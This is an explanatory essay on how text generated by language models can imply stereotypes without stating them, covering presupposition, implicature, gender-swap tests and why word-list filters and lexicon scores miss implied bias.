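# Implicit and Explicit Bias in Generated Text, and Why Word-Based Filters Miss Implied Stereotypes

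## The difference between stated and implied stereotypes

A stereotype is an over-generalised belief about the members of a social group. A text can state such a belief, or it can describe people and events in a way that leads the reader to it. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (Huang, Brahman and colleagues, 2021) gives two pairs of examples. "Women can't park" states a stereotype, while a story in which a man guides a woman into a parking space without being asked suggests much the same thing without making a general remark about women. Likewise, "women are weak" is a plain assertion, whereas "women cry" only suggests that women are emotionally weak. The paper studies stories written by a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

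Researchers define stereotypes in slightly different ways. Abad and Pruden, in *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?* (2013), define gender stereotypes as the features and characteristics that a particular society assigns to men and women. Baumler and Daumé, in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), define stereotypes as over-generalised views about a group. Following a familiar account in social psychology, they say that stereotypes contribute to prejudice (the beliefs a person holds about the group), which contributes to discrimination (actions against it). Neither definition specifies how a text must express a stereotype to convey it, so some further terms are necessary. *Explicit bias* is a stereotype or slight that a text states outright. *Implicit bias* is a stereotype that a text conveys without stating it. The *implied claim* is the unstated proposition about a group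 that a reader draws from the text, written out as a sentence.

The parking scene implies that "women can't park", so both halves of that pair make the same claim, one explicitly and the other implicitly. The crying pair matches less closely because "women are weak" is broader than what tears suggest, and Huang and colleagues insert "emotionally" in brackets to make the two match more closely. Putting an implied claim into words always takes some judgement.

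Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) base the annotation scheme in *Social Bias Frames* on the inference from what a text states to what it implies. Their leading example is the remark that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", from which most listeners will infer that women candidates are less qualified. In another, someone calls a film with an all-Muslim cast a "box office bomb", and the joke implies that Muslims are terrorists. Annotators wrote out these implied claims in short, uniform patterns ("women are ..."), so the same claim looks similar whether it comes from a joke or a complaint. Sap and colleagues start from the premise, which they do not present as a measured frequency, that social bias lies mostly in what people imply and rarely in what they state. Their examples make this easy to believe.

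These cases differ in how much they leave to the reader. "Women cry" names the group and generalises about it, leaving out only the unflattering conclusion. The parking scene mentions one man and one woman on one afternoon, so the reader has to supply both the trait (she could not have managed alone) and the generalisation to women.

Implicit bias is harder to establish than explicit bias. The sentence "Women can't park" states a stereotype on its own, but a single scene of a man helping a woman park can be innocent. Some women do need help with parking, and a story about one of them doesn't insult the rest. The case for bias grows only when many stories show the same pattern, with men giving help and women receiving it. Baumler and Daumé therefore study "distribution-based stereotyping", or how often a whole set of stories conforms to a stereotype or goes against it. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda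 and colleagues (2026) adopt a related principle in *Once Upon a Bias*, an audit of bedtime stories by language models. They argue that when a request leaves a child's interests open, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities and roles in the stories. A single story can be judged by that principle only in comparison with others.

### Two senses of "implicit bias"

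The term has an older meaning in psychology, unrelated to texts. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, argued that attitudes and stereotypes often operate without a person's awareness. On their account, cognition is implicit when "past experience influences judgment in a fashion not introspectively known by the actor". Since people cannot simply report such associations, psychologists look for them indirectly, most often with the Implicit Association Test. A participant sorts words and pictures as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, boys and mathematics might share one key while girls and reading share the other; in another round, the pairing is reversed. A participant who sorts faster in the first round seems to associate mathematics with boys, whatever they would say if asked. Researchers have long debated what exactly the test captures, as *Inference-Time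 Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges.

In this psychological sense, implicit bias is an association in a person's mind, whereas in the parking example it is a meaning that a text leaves unstated. Either can occur without the other. Someone who complains about lowered hiring standards may know what the remark suggests and may have chosen it for that reason, so the bias is implicit in the text but conscious in the speaker. A recruiter can also have an association that shows up in reaction times and never write a sentence that conveys it.

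Work on language models mixes these senses. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) applies a definition from social psychology to models. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) also start from the psychological definition (their example is picturing a woman on hearing the word "nurse"), but they vary how a question identifies a person. One model they tested declined to answer when the question contained the word "Muslim" or the name "Mohammed", but gave a stereotyped answer when it described someone who prays five times a day. That question leaves the person's group unstated, whereas the parking scene makes the characters' genders explicit and leaves a claim about one of them unstated. Yet Vedula and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' findings as support for their own approach, and a reader who sees "implicit bias" in both papers could easily think they measured the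 same thing.

The psychological sense of "implicit" also does not fully apply to language models. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, tested people and models for their associations with a Dutch street variety. They point out that whether a person's attitude counts as implicit depends on the underlying mental process, and that even implicit attitudes need not be fully unconscious. With models, researchers usually call an attitude "explicit" if direct prompting brings it out and "implicit" if an indirect task does. The distinction for models is therefore mainly one of technique and does not support conclusions about an unconscious.

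From here on, "implicit bias" on its own means a stereotype that a text conveys without stating it. The wording makes clear when the term has its psychological sense instead, whether applied to a person or, by extension, to a model.

### What a short prompt leaves open

A language model writes a story one word or part of a word at a time. It computes a probability for every piece that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The user directly controls only the prompt, which is the beginning of the text.

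Prompts for stories tend to be short. Muthukumarana and colleagues give the example "Write a bedtime story for my daughter", which identifies the listener but doesn't say whether she likes astronomy or looking after animals. Replacing "daughter" with "son" wouldn't tell the model about the child's interests either. But the story needs characters who act, perhaps get into difficulties, and decide what to do about them. If the prompt doesn't specify who does each of these things, the model generates those details using probabilities learned from an enormous body of human writing, in which men and women don't play the same parts equally often. If a user asks for a story about a woman driving into town, the model may add a man who helps her park simply because each continuation is likely, without writing a sentence about women in general.

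In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a fragment in which an animal, such as a bear, cat or mouse, says that it must go to the river, the farm, the kitchen or the store. The fragment gives no hint of the animal's gender, but 40.6% of the 23,800 continuations made the animal male and 2.2% made it female. The rest used "it" or "they", or avoided pronouns. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people completed an almost identical fragment, and 39.9% of them wrote a male animal and 13.4% a female one. The comparison is rough because the respondents were volunteers from an online magazine's readership. It still suggests that the models did more than reproduce a human habit, since they made the animal male about as often as people did but female far less often. A reader could go through hundreds of these continuations without finding an objectionable sentence.

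### Why the difference matters for filtering

Developers try to keep stereotypes out of generated text by filtering the training data and by filtering or otherwise restraining what the finished model produces. In both cases, a filter can act only on what it detects, which may differ from what its builders intended. Oldenhof and colleagues describe automated data filters that were meant to remove low-quality text but removed a disproportionate amount of text in non-standard varieties of English, because they treated those varieties as a sign of poor quality.

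Filters mostly fail on stereotypes by letting through text they should catch. The simplest kind, a *lexical filter*, blocks or flags text that contains listed words or phrases. It can catch "women can't park" but not the parking scene, which mentions only a man, a woman, a car and a space. The scene also includes the verb "cry", but nobody could sensibly ban that word. Huang and colleagues write that biases "may not manifest themselves lexically", which is why they used software that infers what an event suggests about the people in it.

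If a developer filters text with a word list and then checks the result with a similar list, the text will pass even if implied stereotypes remain, because both lists detect only stated ones. Something similar may already have happened with language models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* notes that many systems designed to be explicitly unbiased still show bias in the psychological sense on indirect tests.

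### What stereotyped stories do to readers

Implied stereotypes matter more if they affect readers, and children clearly encounter them. Molly Lewis of Carnegie Mellon University and her team examined 247 books that adults commonly read to children aged five and under. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they found rich information about gender "presented in subtle ways", in some cases with stronger stereotypes than in books for adults. This finding concerns the content of the books, and there is less evidence than one might expect on whether they change their readers.

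The most useful experiment is in *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). At a science centre, researchers read two very short stories aloud to each of 336 children aged six to eleven. In the stereotyped version, a boy liked mathematics and grew up to have a job such as teaching it at a university, while a girl liked reading and grew up to have a job such as writing. A second version swapped the genders, and a control version replaced the school subjects with swimming and tennis. The children then took a child's version of the Implicit Association Test, on which zero means no association and a positive score means the child associates mathematics with boys. The average score was 0.20 after the stereotyped stories, 0.10 after the control stories and 0.02 after the reversed ones.

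The gap between the stereotyped and the reversed stories was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), which is a lot for a few minutes of listening. The gap between the stereotyped and the control stories was smaller (d = 0.30), and the evidence for it is weaker because Block and colleagues collected the control group some months later and did not assign children to it at random. They found no significant effect on how strongly children associated mathematics with themselves. They also don't know how long the change lasts. In adults, the effects of several similar interventions on racial associations disappeared within a day.

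This experiment is only partly relevant to implied stereotypes. The stories were about individual children, so listeners were left to generalize from one boy to boys as a group, as in the parking scene. But the stories openly described the characters' talents and tastes. A scene that only implies these might have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if listeners are less inclined to resist conclusions they draw themselves. The experiment did not compare stated and implied versions of the same stereotype. It also measured implicit bias in the psychological sense, which is not the same as what a child later says or does.

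Older research covers longer exposure and more varied outcomes, but much of it tests whether unconventional stories weaken stereotypes, not whether conventional ones strengthen them. Abad and Pruden review a study in which first graders who used gender-fair reading textbooks for a school year judged more activities suitable for both sexes than those who used stereotyped ones. In Zimbabwe, over 73% of girls who had read about women in non-traditional careers for a year changed their career plans toward such careers, but they still believed that some household tasks belong only to men or only to women. In another study, preschoolers' stereotyped thinking decreased at first, but the change was no longer evident a week later. Some children misremembered unconventional stories as fitting the stereotype, even after being corrected. As of 2013, Abad and Pruden knew of no study that had tested for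 lasting change. More than a decade later, *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, still describes the evidence on how biased textbooks affect children as limited.

None of these experiments used machine-written stories, and Muthukumarana and colleagues state that the differences they found in such stories do not establish psychological harm to children. The experiments that do involve language models concern people who write with them. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 students wrote a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The male and female versions differed only in name and pronouns. The researchers measured the share of sentences that presented the person as acting and achieving. Among students without AI help, that share was 0.117 higher for men than for women. The gap widened to 0.242 among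 students using a model instructed to follow gender stereotypes, almost entirely because the essays about women changed. With a neutrally instructed model, the gap was 0.032 and no longer significant. The result shows that a model's bias can pass into human writing, but because the researchers deliberately instructed the model to be biased, it is little evidence of how often ordinary assistants cause this.

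Steering writers away from stereotypes seems to be harder than steering them toward stereotypes. Baumler and Daumé gave some of their 414 participants word suggestions that went against stereotypes, such as a female pronoun for a president. This increased the number of unconventional stories in some scenarios, but these never outnumbered the conventional ones. Participants also overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotyped ones. Baumler and Daumé say it is less clear how word suggestions affect the people who read the resulting text.

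## How a text implies a stereotype it never states

Readers infer a claim that a text doesn't state by adding something of their own, usually everyday knowledge or a belief about the group concerned. In some sentences, a single word makes the sentence hard to understand unless the reader assumes the stereotype. Other sentences use only neutral words, and a reader unfamiliar with the stereotype would notice only the plot. This difference matters for detecting implicit bias because it determines whether a single text contains anything to detect.

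### Presupposition

*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a study of age in generated stories, takes its title from a language model's story about an older woman's career. The sentence praises Margaret, but it also depends on the idea that age makes people less eager for change, since otherwise there would be no reason to write "despite".

Linguists call an assumption that a sentence takes for granted in this way a *presupposition*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many words and constructions that trigger one. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. "Despite", "although" and "even though" are concessives, and König (1985), in *On the History of Concessive Connectives in English*, writes their presupposition as "Normally (if p, then not-q)", where p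 is the fact that the concessive introduces and q is the main statement. In Margaret's case, the presupposition is that normally, if someone is as old as she is, they are not eager to make a change. The reader also has to infer that "her age" means old age, since the same words about a nine-year-old who wants to run a company would refer to her youth.

The standard test for a presupposition is to put the sentence inside a question, a denial or an "if" clause and check whether the assumption remains. König's example is "Does Fred want to go out for a walk even though it is raining?" The question leaves open whether Fred wants a walk, but it still conveys that rain normally keeps people indoors. "Was Margaret eager to make a change despite her age?" likewise leaves her eagerness open but still presents her age as an obstacle. This makes the stereotype awkward to contradict. A reader who answers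 that Margaret wasn't eager has still accepted the assumption about age. To reject it, the reader has to set the question aside and ask what her age has to do with it.

Linguists disagree about how strong that assumption is. Zhu (2019), in *Even though as even if*, observes that almost all earlier accounts of such words rely on a conditional like König's, and gives counterexamples. "Although the underdog contestant made the finals, she didn't win the contest" sounds fine, yet nobody thinks that finalists normally win. Zhu proposes that the speaker assumes only that a finalist is more likely to win than someone who didn't make the finals. The proposal concerns "although" and "even though", but if it also holds for "despite", the Margaret sentence presupposes only that an older person is less likely to be eager for change than a younger one. That is milder than "older people don't want change",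 and some readers would call it an ordinary observation. An annotator who writes down the stronger version would be going further than the wording requires.

Other small words work similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* adapts the example "The queen is English and therefore brave" from H. P. Grice, the philosopher who first studied systematically how speakers mean more than their sentences do. Without "therefore", the sentence still attributes both qualities to the queen but no longer suggests that being brave follows from being English. In the same way, changing the Margaret sentence to "Margaret was sixty-eight and eager to make a change" keeps the description of her but removes the assumption about age.

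Phrasing that contains no such trigger can also reveal an expectation. *How Stereotypes Are Shared Through Language* (Beukeboom and Burgers, 2019), a review of research on biased language, describes a speaker who thinks garbage men are stupid and meets a clever one. This speaker is likely to call the man "not stupid", while someone without the expectation would call him "smart". Similarly, people tend to mention a surgeon's sex only when the surgeon is a woman. A listener can infer the speaker's expectation from either phrase, even though neither is an insult.

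### Conversational implicature

Grice's best-known idea is the *conversational implicature*, which is something a speaker conveys beyond their literal words and which depends on the conversation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. She means that she isn't going, although she doesn't say so. Alan works this out from his own question, the assumption that she is answering it, and his knowledge that going to a party isn't work. If he had asked what she was doing today, the same words would have conveyed something else.

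The hiring remark from Sap and colleagues, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", can be analyzed the same way. Suppose someone at a meeting proposes hiring more women and a colleague replies with this sentence. Nobody had mentioned standards, so the listeners look for a reason the colleague would. The reply is relevant if hiring more women would mean lowering the standards, which would be true only if too few women meet them now. So the listeners conclude that women are less qualified, usually without noticing that they have made an inference. This conclusion depends on what the standards are. If they were a minimum height for security guards, the listeners would infer only that women tend to be shorter.

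A speaker can cancel a conversational implicature by saying more. "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women, and we won't have to, because this year's strongest applicants are women" is coherent. The implication in the Margaret sentence is harder to cancel this way. "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change, and age has no bearing on that" reads as if the writer changed their mind halfway through. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general account, in which speakers can cancel implicatures freely but can escape the presupposition of a plain statement only by retracting it.

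Because the implicature is cancellable, the colleague can also deny it afterwards ("I only said that standards matter"). On the usual view, someone who implies something false misleads the listener but does not lie. Implicature is therefore convenient for making a claim that the speaker would rather not defend.

The standards remark is only partly an implicature, though. Ordinary implicatures usually disappear in questions, but "Should we lower our standards to hire more women?" carries much the same suggestion as the remark. This is probably because the phrase "lower our standards to hire more women" presents lower standards as a way to hire women, whether the speaker recommends it, rejects it or asks about it. That part of the claim behaves like a presupposition, and the context supplies the rest.

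Grice's account also assumes a speaker who means something, and it is debatable whether a language model does. But a text can imply a claim without that intention, because the implication depends only on what a reader infers. People often imply things unintentionally too. *Exposure to Linguistic Bias* (Collins, 2015) describes a line of research that treats biased wording as an unintentional expression of belief. Some sentences also have a customary implicature whoever writes them. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all athletes do, even in a machine-written article.

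### From an event to a trait

Stories consist largely of events, and readers work out from them what the characters are like. For example, when a woman cries, the reader concludes that she is emotional. No particular word triggers this conclusion, and it doesn't require anyone to have intended it. The reader makes a *commonsense inference*, using everyday knowledge to fill in what an event suggests about someone's traits, motives or feelings.

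The parking scene from Huang and colleagues shows how many steps this can take. Written out as premises and conclusions, one route to the stereotype is:

1. A woman is parking, and a man guides her into the space although she hasn't asked him to.
2. People usually step in like this when they see that someone can't manage.
3. So this woman couldn't manage to park by herself.
4. She is typical of women in this respect.
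5. So women can't park.

The text contains only the event in the first line. The reader adds the belief about why people step in and the belief that this driver is typical of women. The second belief turns the scene into a stereotype. A reader who adds only the first concludes that this one woman drives badly. Another reader might think that some men assume women can't park, and take the scene as a joke at the man's expense.

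A later sentence can undermine different steps of the argument. If the man turns out to be the car-park attendant, who has guided in every driver that morning, his help no longer shows that the woman was struggling. If the story adds that she passed her driving test the day before, she may still have been struggling, but inexperience explains it and nothing follows about women. If she waves him away and parks in one go, that contradicts the idea that she couldn't manage. All three versions include the same event, so the sentence describing it isn't enough to show what the whole story implies.

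Cancelling the conclusion may not remove the stereotype from the reader's mind. A story in which the woman proves the man wrong works best if readers already know what he was thinking. Beukeboom and Burgers make the related argument that a phrase such as "not stupid", which brings up an expectation in order to deny it, can help to maintain that expectation.

The wording of an event can affect how easily readers infer a stable trait from one person's behaviour. A writer might report the same incident as "she kicks him", "she hates him" or "she is aggressive". Each version is more abstract than the one before and conveys more about her character and less about the situation. Maass (1989), in *Language use in intergroup contexts*, found that people described good behaviour by their own group and bad behaviour by another group in more abstract terms than the reverse. The pattern appeared both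 when participants chose from fixed answers and when they used their own words. Such wording makes a group's own virtues and its rivals' faults seem like lasting traits.

Later researchers found a broader tendency, the *linguistic expectancy bias*, in which people describe behaviour more abstractly when it fits a stereotype, whichever group is involved. Beukeboom and Burgers illustrate it with "the woman is emotional" and "the man is crying". Both can describe someone in tears, but the first presents the tears as part of the woman's character. People are also more likely to explain behaviour that goes against a stereotype, for example by adding that the man has had a rough day, which attributes his tears to circumstances. *Communication of stereotypes* (Schoel and Roessel, 2014) studied German and Turkish adolescents at school and found the expectancy bias throughout, whereas the tendency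 to protect one's own group appeared only under some numerical balances between the groups. The expectancy bias is also easier to apply to a language model, which has no obvious group of its own to protect. *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (2025) applies it by measuring how abstract a model's language becomes when the model is instructed to adopt a persona.

*Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) treats generalisation as a central mechanism by which texts imply stereotypes. A text can generalise across situations, as when it calls a person "emotional", or across people, as when it says "women cry".

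### Roles and defaults

Some implied claims depend on the whole plot. For example, a story might have a girl notice that the family's boat has come loose, her brother swim out and tie it up, and the girl thank him. No sentence is objectionable. To get a stereotype from the story, the reader has to assume that characters get the parts that suit them, so that the one who solves the problem is capable and the one who waits is not. A search for individual suspicious events would find little, because the implication comes from how the brother's part compares with his sister's.

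Counting who solves the problem can still miss an implied stereotype. In one of the stories that Sojib and colleagues collected, a daughter decides to renovate her father's longtime home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." He gets help and affection, but her help replaces his choice, which suggests that he can't judge for himself. Sojib and colleagues point out that receiving help doesn't by itself make a character look incapable.

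A text can also convey something through who appears in it. Huang and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate 9,796 very short stories from titles alone. Their software identified a male protagonist in 3,619 stories and a female one in 2,078; most of the others had a first-person narrator. Human-written stories for the same titles had a smaller imbalance, with 4,231 male protagonists and 3,127 female ones. Such an imbalance implies something about men and women only if the reader assumes that a character who appears without explanation is the normal case. Thousands of stories with male protagonists might give the reader a reason to assume this, though a single story does not.

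Selective description has a similar effect on the characters who do appear. Beukeboom and Burgers cite studies of American sports broadcasts in which announcers more often stressed the athleticism of African-American players and the intelligence and character of White players. Every comment could have been accurate, because the unflattering comparison came from what the announcers tended to leave out about each group.

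### Whether the stereotype is only the reader's

An obvious objection to much of this is that one crying woman in one story implies nothing about women in general. Only a particular person cries in the text, and the reader makes every inference from her to other women, so the stereotype may come from the reader too. On this view, the prejudice an analyst finds in the parking scene mostly reflects what analysts believe about women drivers.

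The objection seems right for the parking scene on its own, but not for Margaret. A reader who has never come across either stereotype would learn from the parking scene only that a man once helped a woman park. The same reader would gather from "despite her age" that age is supposed to make people less eager for change, because the sentence is hard to understand otherwise. Philosophers of language call this *accommodation*. A hearer who lacks a belief that the speaker takes for granted adjusts to fit it. The reader may later reject the belief, but got it from the text.

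Experiments with invented groups support this reply, at least for general statements. In studies that Beukeboom and Burgers review, preschool children and adults read a picture book about fictional people called Zarpies, about whom they could not already have had a stereotype. Some heard general sentences such as "Zarpies hate ice cream", others heard "This Zarpie hates ice cream", and in one of the studies a third group heard "This hates ice cream". Those who heard the general sentences were the most likely to think the characteristics were inborn and to expect them in new Zarpies. Sentences about a single Zarpie had a weaker effect, but a stronger one than sentences that left out the group's name. So a description of one person may encourage some generalisation if it labels the person as a member of a group. But the participants saw a whole book of such descriptions, so the result is weak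 evidence about a single description of a crying woman.

General sentences are also hard to refute. One boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks", but he doesn't disprove "boys play with trucks". Likewise, one woman who doesn't cry doesn't disprove "women cry".

For scenes like the parking one, the reply is different and requires looking at many of them together. Beukeboom and Burgers define linguistic bias as a "systematic asymmetry" in the choice of language, meaning a general pattern rather than one speaker's quirk. Suppose that in a thousand stories women regularly need help with their cars and men hardly ever do. A reader of the whole collection no longer has to supply the premise missing from each story, that the woman in the parking scene is typical, because she is typical of the women in the collection.

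Bias in one text therefore differs from bias in a distribution of texts. An editor who reads closely can find bias in one text and remove it by changing a phrase such as "despite her age". Bias in a distribution may not appear in any single story, and rewriting one parking scene would barely change the overall pattern. Young protagonists dominate the stories that Sojib and colleagues study, and they consider no individual story inherently biased but find the repetition concerning. The repetition matters to actual readers only if they encounter enough of it. A child who hears a new story every night gradually might, but someone who asks a model for just one story does not.

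### The gender-swap test

A simple way to look for either kind of bias is to change a character's gender, keep everything else the same and compare the results.

Swapping the gender in a single sentence can expose a premise that the reader supplied without noticing. "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more men" leaves most listeners wondering what the speaker is worried about, unless they expect men to do worse in that workplace, as they might in a nursery. The original remark needed no such setting, so listeners must have already had a belief about women in mind. However, "Despite his age, Martin was eager to make a change" carries the same assumption as the sentence about Margaret. The sentence is still biased, but its stereotype concerns age, which a gender swap leaves unchanged.

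To apply the test to a model, a researcher compares two sets of stories whose prompts differ only in a word such as "daughter" or "son". A single pair of stories proves little, because even identical prompts usually produce different stories. The researcher needs many stories from each prompt, and the difference between the sets has to be larger than the chance variation within them would produce. If it is, the changed word caused it, since nothing else in the prompts differed.

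In practice, it is hard to change only one thing. A first name can suggest age and class as well as gender. Sojib and colleagues varied only the age phrase in their prompts, but they acknowledge that a story "for an older adult" could mean a story for an older audience, whatever the hero's age.

A difference can also be reliable without being a stereotype. Stories about women will mention pregnancy more often than stories about men, and that needs no correction. If daughters get gentler stories than sons, the test shows only that the model treats them differently. Someone has to judge separately whether the girls' stories are too gentle or the boys' not gentle enough.

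The absence of a difference also does not prove that the stories imply nothing. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "she cried when the bank refused the loan" and "he cried when the bank refused the loan". The sentences differ only in the pronoun, but people look harder for an explanation when behaviour goes against a stereotype, so they may attribute his tears to the loan and hers to her temperament. In that case the objection about the reader's own stereotype is correct, and making the model treat men and women identically would not help.

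The test also cannot show which gender the model uses by default, because every prompt specifies one. Measuring the default requires a separate set of prompts that don't mention gender.

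## What word lists and lexicon scores measure, and what they cannot see

The gender-swap test produces two sets of stories, and the researcher then has to measure how they differ. The easiest way is to count words. Developers also use word lists to decide which texts a model should learn from. These methods range from banning certain words to computing scores that take grammar into account, but they all require someone to decide beforehand what each word indicates.

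### From banned words to scores

A *blocklist* is the simplest lexical filter. Software compares every word of a document with the list and drops the whole document if it finds even one match, however long the document is.

A category count is the fraction of a text's words that are on a list for a category, such as appearance ("beautiful", "slender", "hair"). *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) uses this fraction to measure bias in advertisements written by the language model GPT-3. Multiplying it by 1,000 makes it easier to read, so six appearance words in a 400-word story become 15 per 1,000. Some lexicons also rate their words. One used in the same study rates each word from 0 to 1 for how pleasant, exciting and dominant it is, and the study counts a word if it scores above 0.75 on any of these.

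No list contains every relevant word, and embeddings are a way around this. An embedding represents each word as a long series of numbers, called a vector, and words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. Huang and colleagues use vectors of 300 numbers. They compute the association between a word x and a list L as

S(x, L) = (1/|L|) × Σ cos(e(x), e(a)), summed over every word a in L,

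where e(x) is the vector for x and |L| is the number of words in the list. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is therefore the word's average similarity to the list, and "gorgeous" can score high on an appearance list that doesn't include it.

To measure power, Huang and colleagues use two word lists, one for strength and one for weakness. They average the word vectors in each list and subtract the weakness average from the strength average. The result is a direction from weakness to strength, and a word scores above zero if its vector points more toward strength. They apply these formulas to traits that their software infers about a character, but a researcher can apply them just as easily to the words of the story itself.

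### Two sentences with the same words

"The man guided the woman into the space" summarizes the parking scene and fits a stereotype about women drivers. "The woman guided the man into the space" does not fit that stereotype, and some readers would say it goes against one.

Both sentences contain "the" three times and "man", "woman", "guided", "into" and "space" once each. A blocklist lets both through. If a list of power words includes "guided", each sentence has one listed word in eight, or 125 per 1,000. The average embedding similarity is also the same, because both averages use the same eight numbers. Adding words to the list or adjusting their weights would not help, because any score that depends only on how often each word occurs is the same for two texts with the same word counts.

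Collecting more stories doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Researchers usually sort stories by the protagonist's gender before they count words. Suppose a model writes 2,000 stories in which a man guides a woman into a parking space, and the protagonist is the woman in half of them and the man in the other half. If each story uses the word "guided" once, it occurs 1,000 times in each group. The count shows no difference between men and women, even though every story contains the stereotype.

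Unlike the example, real stories rarely differ only in word order. A character who receives help may also sigh, apologise or say thank you, and a count could pick up those words. Huang and colleagues replaced the characters' names and pronouns with neutral placeholders and trained a simple classifier on word counts to guess the protagonist's gender from a single sentence. It was right 57% of the time, so the remaining words in one sentence carry very little information about gender, although a weak trace may still add up over thousands of sentences.

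Another possible remedy is to count short sequences of words. Counting word pairs distinguishes the two sentences because only one contains "man guided". But this works only because "man" comes right before the verb. In "the man from the café guided the woman", the pair is "café guided". Classifiers can also learn from longer sequences, and the next section covers how they perform on implicit hate speech.

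Phrase lists work better when the implied claim depends on fixed wording. A filter that searches for "despite her age" would find the sentence about Margaret. It would also flag the same words about a child, and it would miss "At sixty-eight, Margaret was still eager to make a change", which hints at the same expectation. The parking scene contains no phrase that a filter could search for.

### Lexicons that track who acts on whom

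To tell the two parking sentences apart reliably, a method needs information about who guided whom. *Connotation frames* record what a verb suggests about each participant. Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) developed two such frames in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*. They call the participant who acts the agent and the one acted upon the theme. In an active sentence, these are usually the subject and the object.

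The power frame compares the power of a verb's agent with that of its theme. In "He implored the tribunal to show mercy", the agent has less power than the theme, but "demanded" would give him more. The agency frame covers only the agent, and records whether the verb makes that person seem decisive and able to drive their own story. Someone who "determines" things has high agency, while a princess who "waited for her prince" has low.

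Crowdworkers rated about 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency, with three workers labeling each verb. They saw placeholders ("X rescued Y") so that a character's gender could not influence them. Their agreement was modest, at 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of workers chose the same label only 56% of the time for power and 51% for agency. They seldom chose opposite labels, though, and if a middle label counts as agreeing with either extreme, agreement rises to 96% and 94%. The lexicon is therefore fairly reliable on whether "dominate" gives the agent more or less power than the theme, but less reliable on whether a milder verb implies any difference in power.

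To score a text, software parses each sentence to find the agent and theme of each verb, looks up the verb in the lexicon, and credits the result to the characters. Sap and colleagues did this for about 21,000 characters in 772 film scripts. They controlled for how much text each character had, since only about a third of the characters were women. In their regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in a character's score for high-agency verbs was associated with about 61% lower odds that the character was a woman. For verbs that give the agent power over someone else, the odds were about 37% lower.

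The frames also show differences between characters that counting characters or conversations misses. *Cinderella* and *Frozen* both pass the Bechdel test, which requires two named women to talk to each other about something other than a man. In the films' plot summaries, however, Elsa from *Frozen* had high power and agency, while Cinderella and Elsa's sister Anna, also protagonists, had considerably less of both.

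Applied to the parking sentences, the method gives the agent and the theme different power scores, which word counts could not do. The table's scores are based on the assumption that annotators would label "guide" as giving the agent more power than the theme, so the agent gets +1 and the theme gets −1.

| Method | "The man guided the woman into the space" | "The woman guided the man into the space" |
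|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | passes | passes |
| Count of power words, with "guided" on the list | 125 per 1,000 | 125 per 1,000 |
| Average similarity to a list of power words | some value | the same value |
| Power frame | man +1, woman −1 | woman +1, man −1 |

Over many stories, these scores could show that men mostly guide and women are mostly guided. They would not show the stereotype that women can't park, because the frame contains nothing about parking or skill. The woman gets the same −1 whether or not she wanted help, and whether or not the man is the car-park attendant.

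The score also depends on how the writer phrases the event. In "With a man waving from the pavement, the woman finally squeezed the car into the space", the woman is the agent of an active verb and the man doesn't act on anyone. The frame might well give her a high agency score. A reader would still notice that she needed a man to direct her, and the word "finally" makes her look worse.

In the film lexicon, 72.8% of verbs give the agent (whoever performs the action) more power than the theme, and 78.1% give the agent high agency. A character can therefore get a high score largely by being the subject of many sentences. That is some evidence of importance in a story, but a crude measure of how capable a character seems.

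Fixed labels cause other errors. Pushing someone's wheelchair suggests something quite different about a person than pushing someone to the ground. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) adapts verb scores to the context, using a language model's representation of each word in its sentence, and then averages the scores for each person. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) changes the annotation. Its annotators rated 300 verbs, each in three contexts from newspaper articles, so they saw "the firefighter rescued the boy" where earlier annotators had seen only X and Y. This makes the labels more realistic but removes some of the protection that placeholders gave against annotators' own stereotypes, such as those about firefighters and boys.

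Parsing can also introduce errors. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) applied the agency lexicon to newspaper text about LGBTQ people and examined a sample by hand. The low-agency labels were mostly accurate, but several high-agency labels were wrong. In one sentence, "homosexual" appeared in the subject of "violate" but described relationships, not people, so the method wrongly attributed high agency to gay people.

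Researchers can also lose the advantage of the frames by simplifying them. The study of job advertisements merged the verbs for high power and high agency into one list and counted how many appeared in each advertisement. That may be adequate for an advertisement, which mostly addresses one reader. In a story, it would bring back the original problem, because the count would show that somebody dominated somebody but not who. The full method is still used, as in *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), which compares how Wikipedia's language editions portray the parties to wars. An army that "defeated" another has power and agency, while one that "survived" seems more vulnerable.

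### What the C4 blocklist removed

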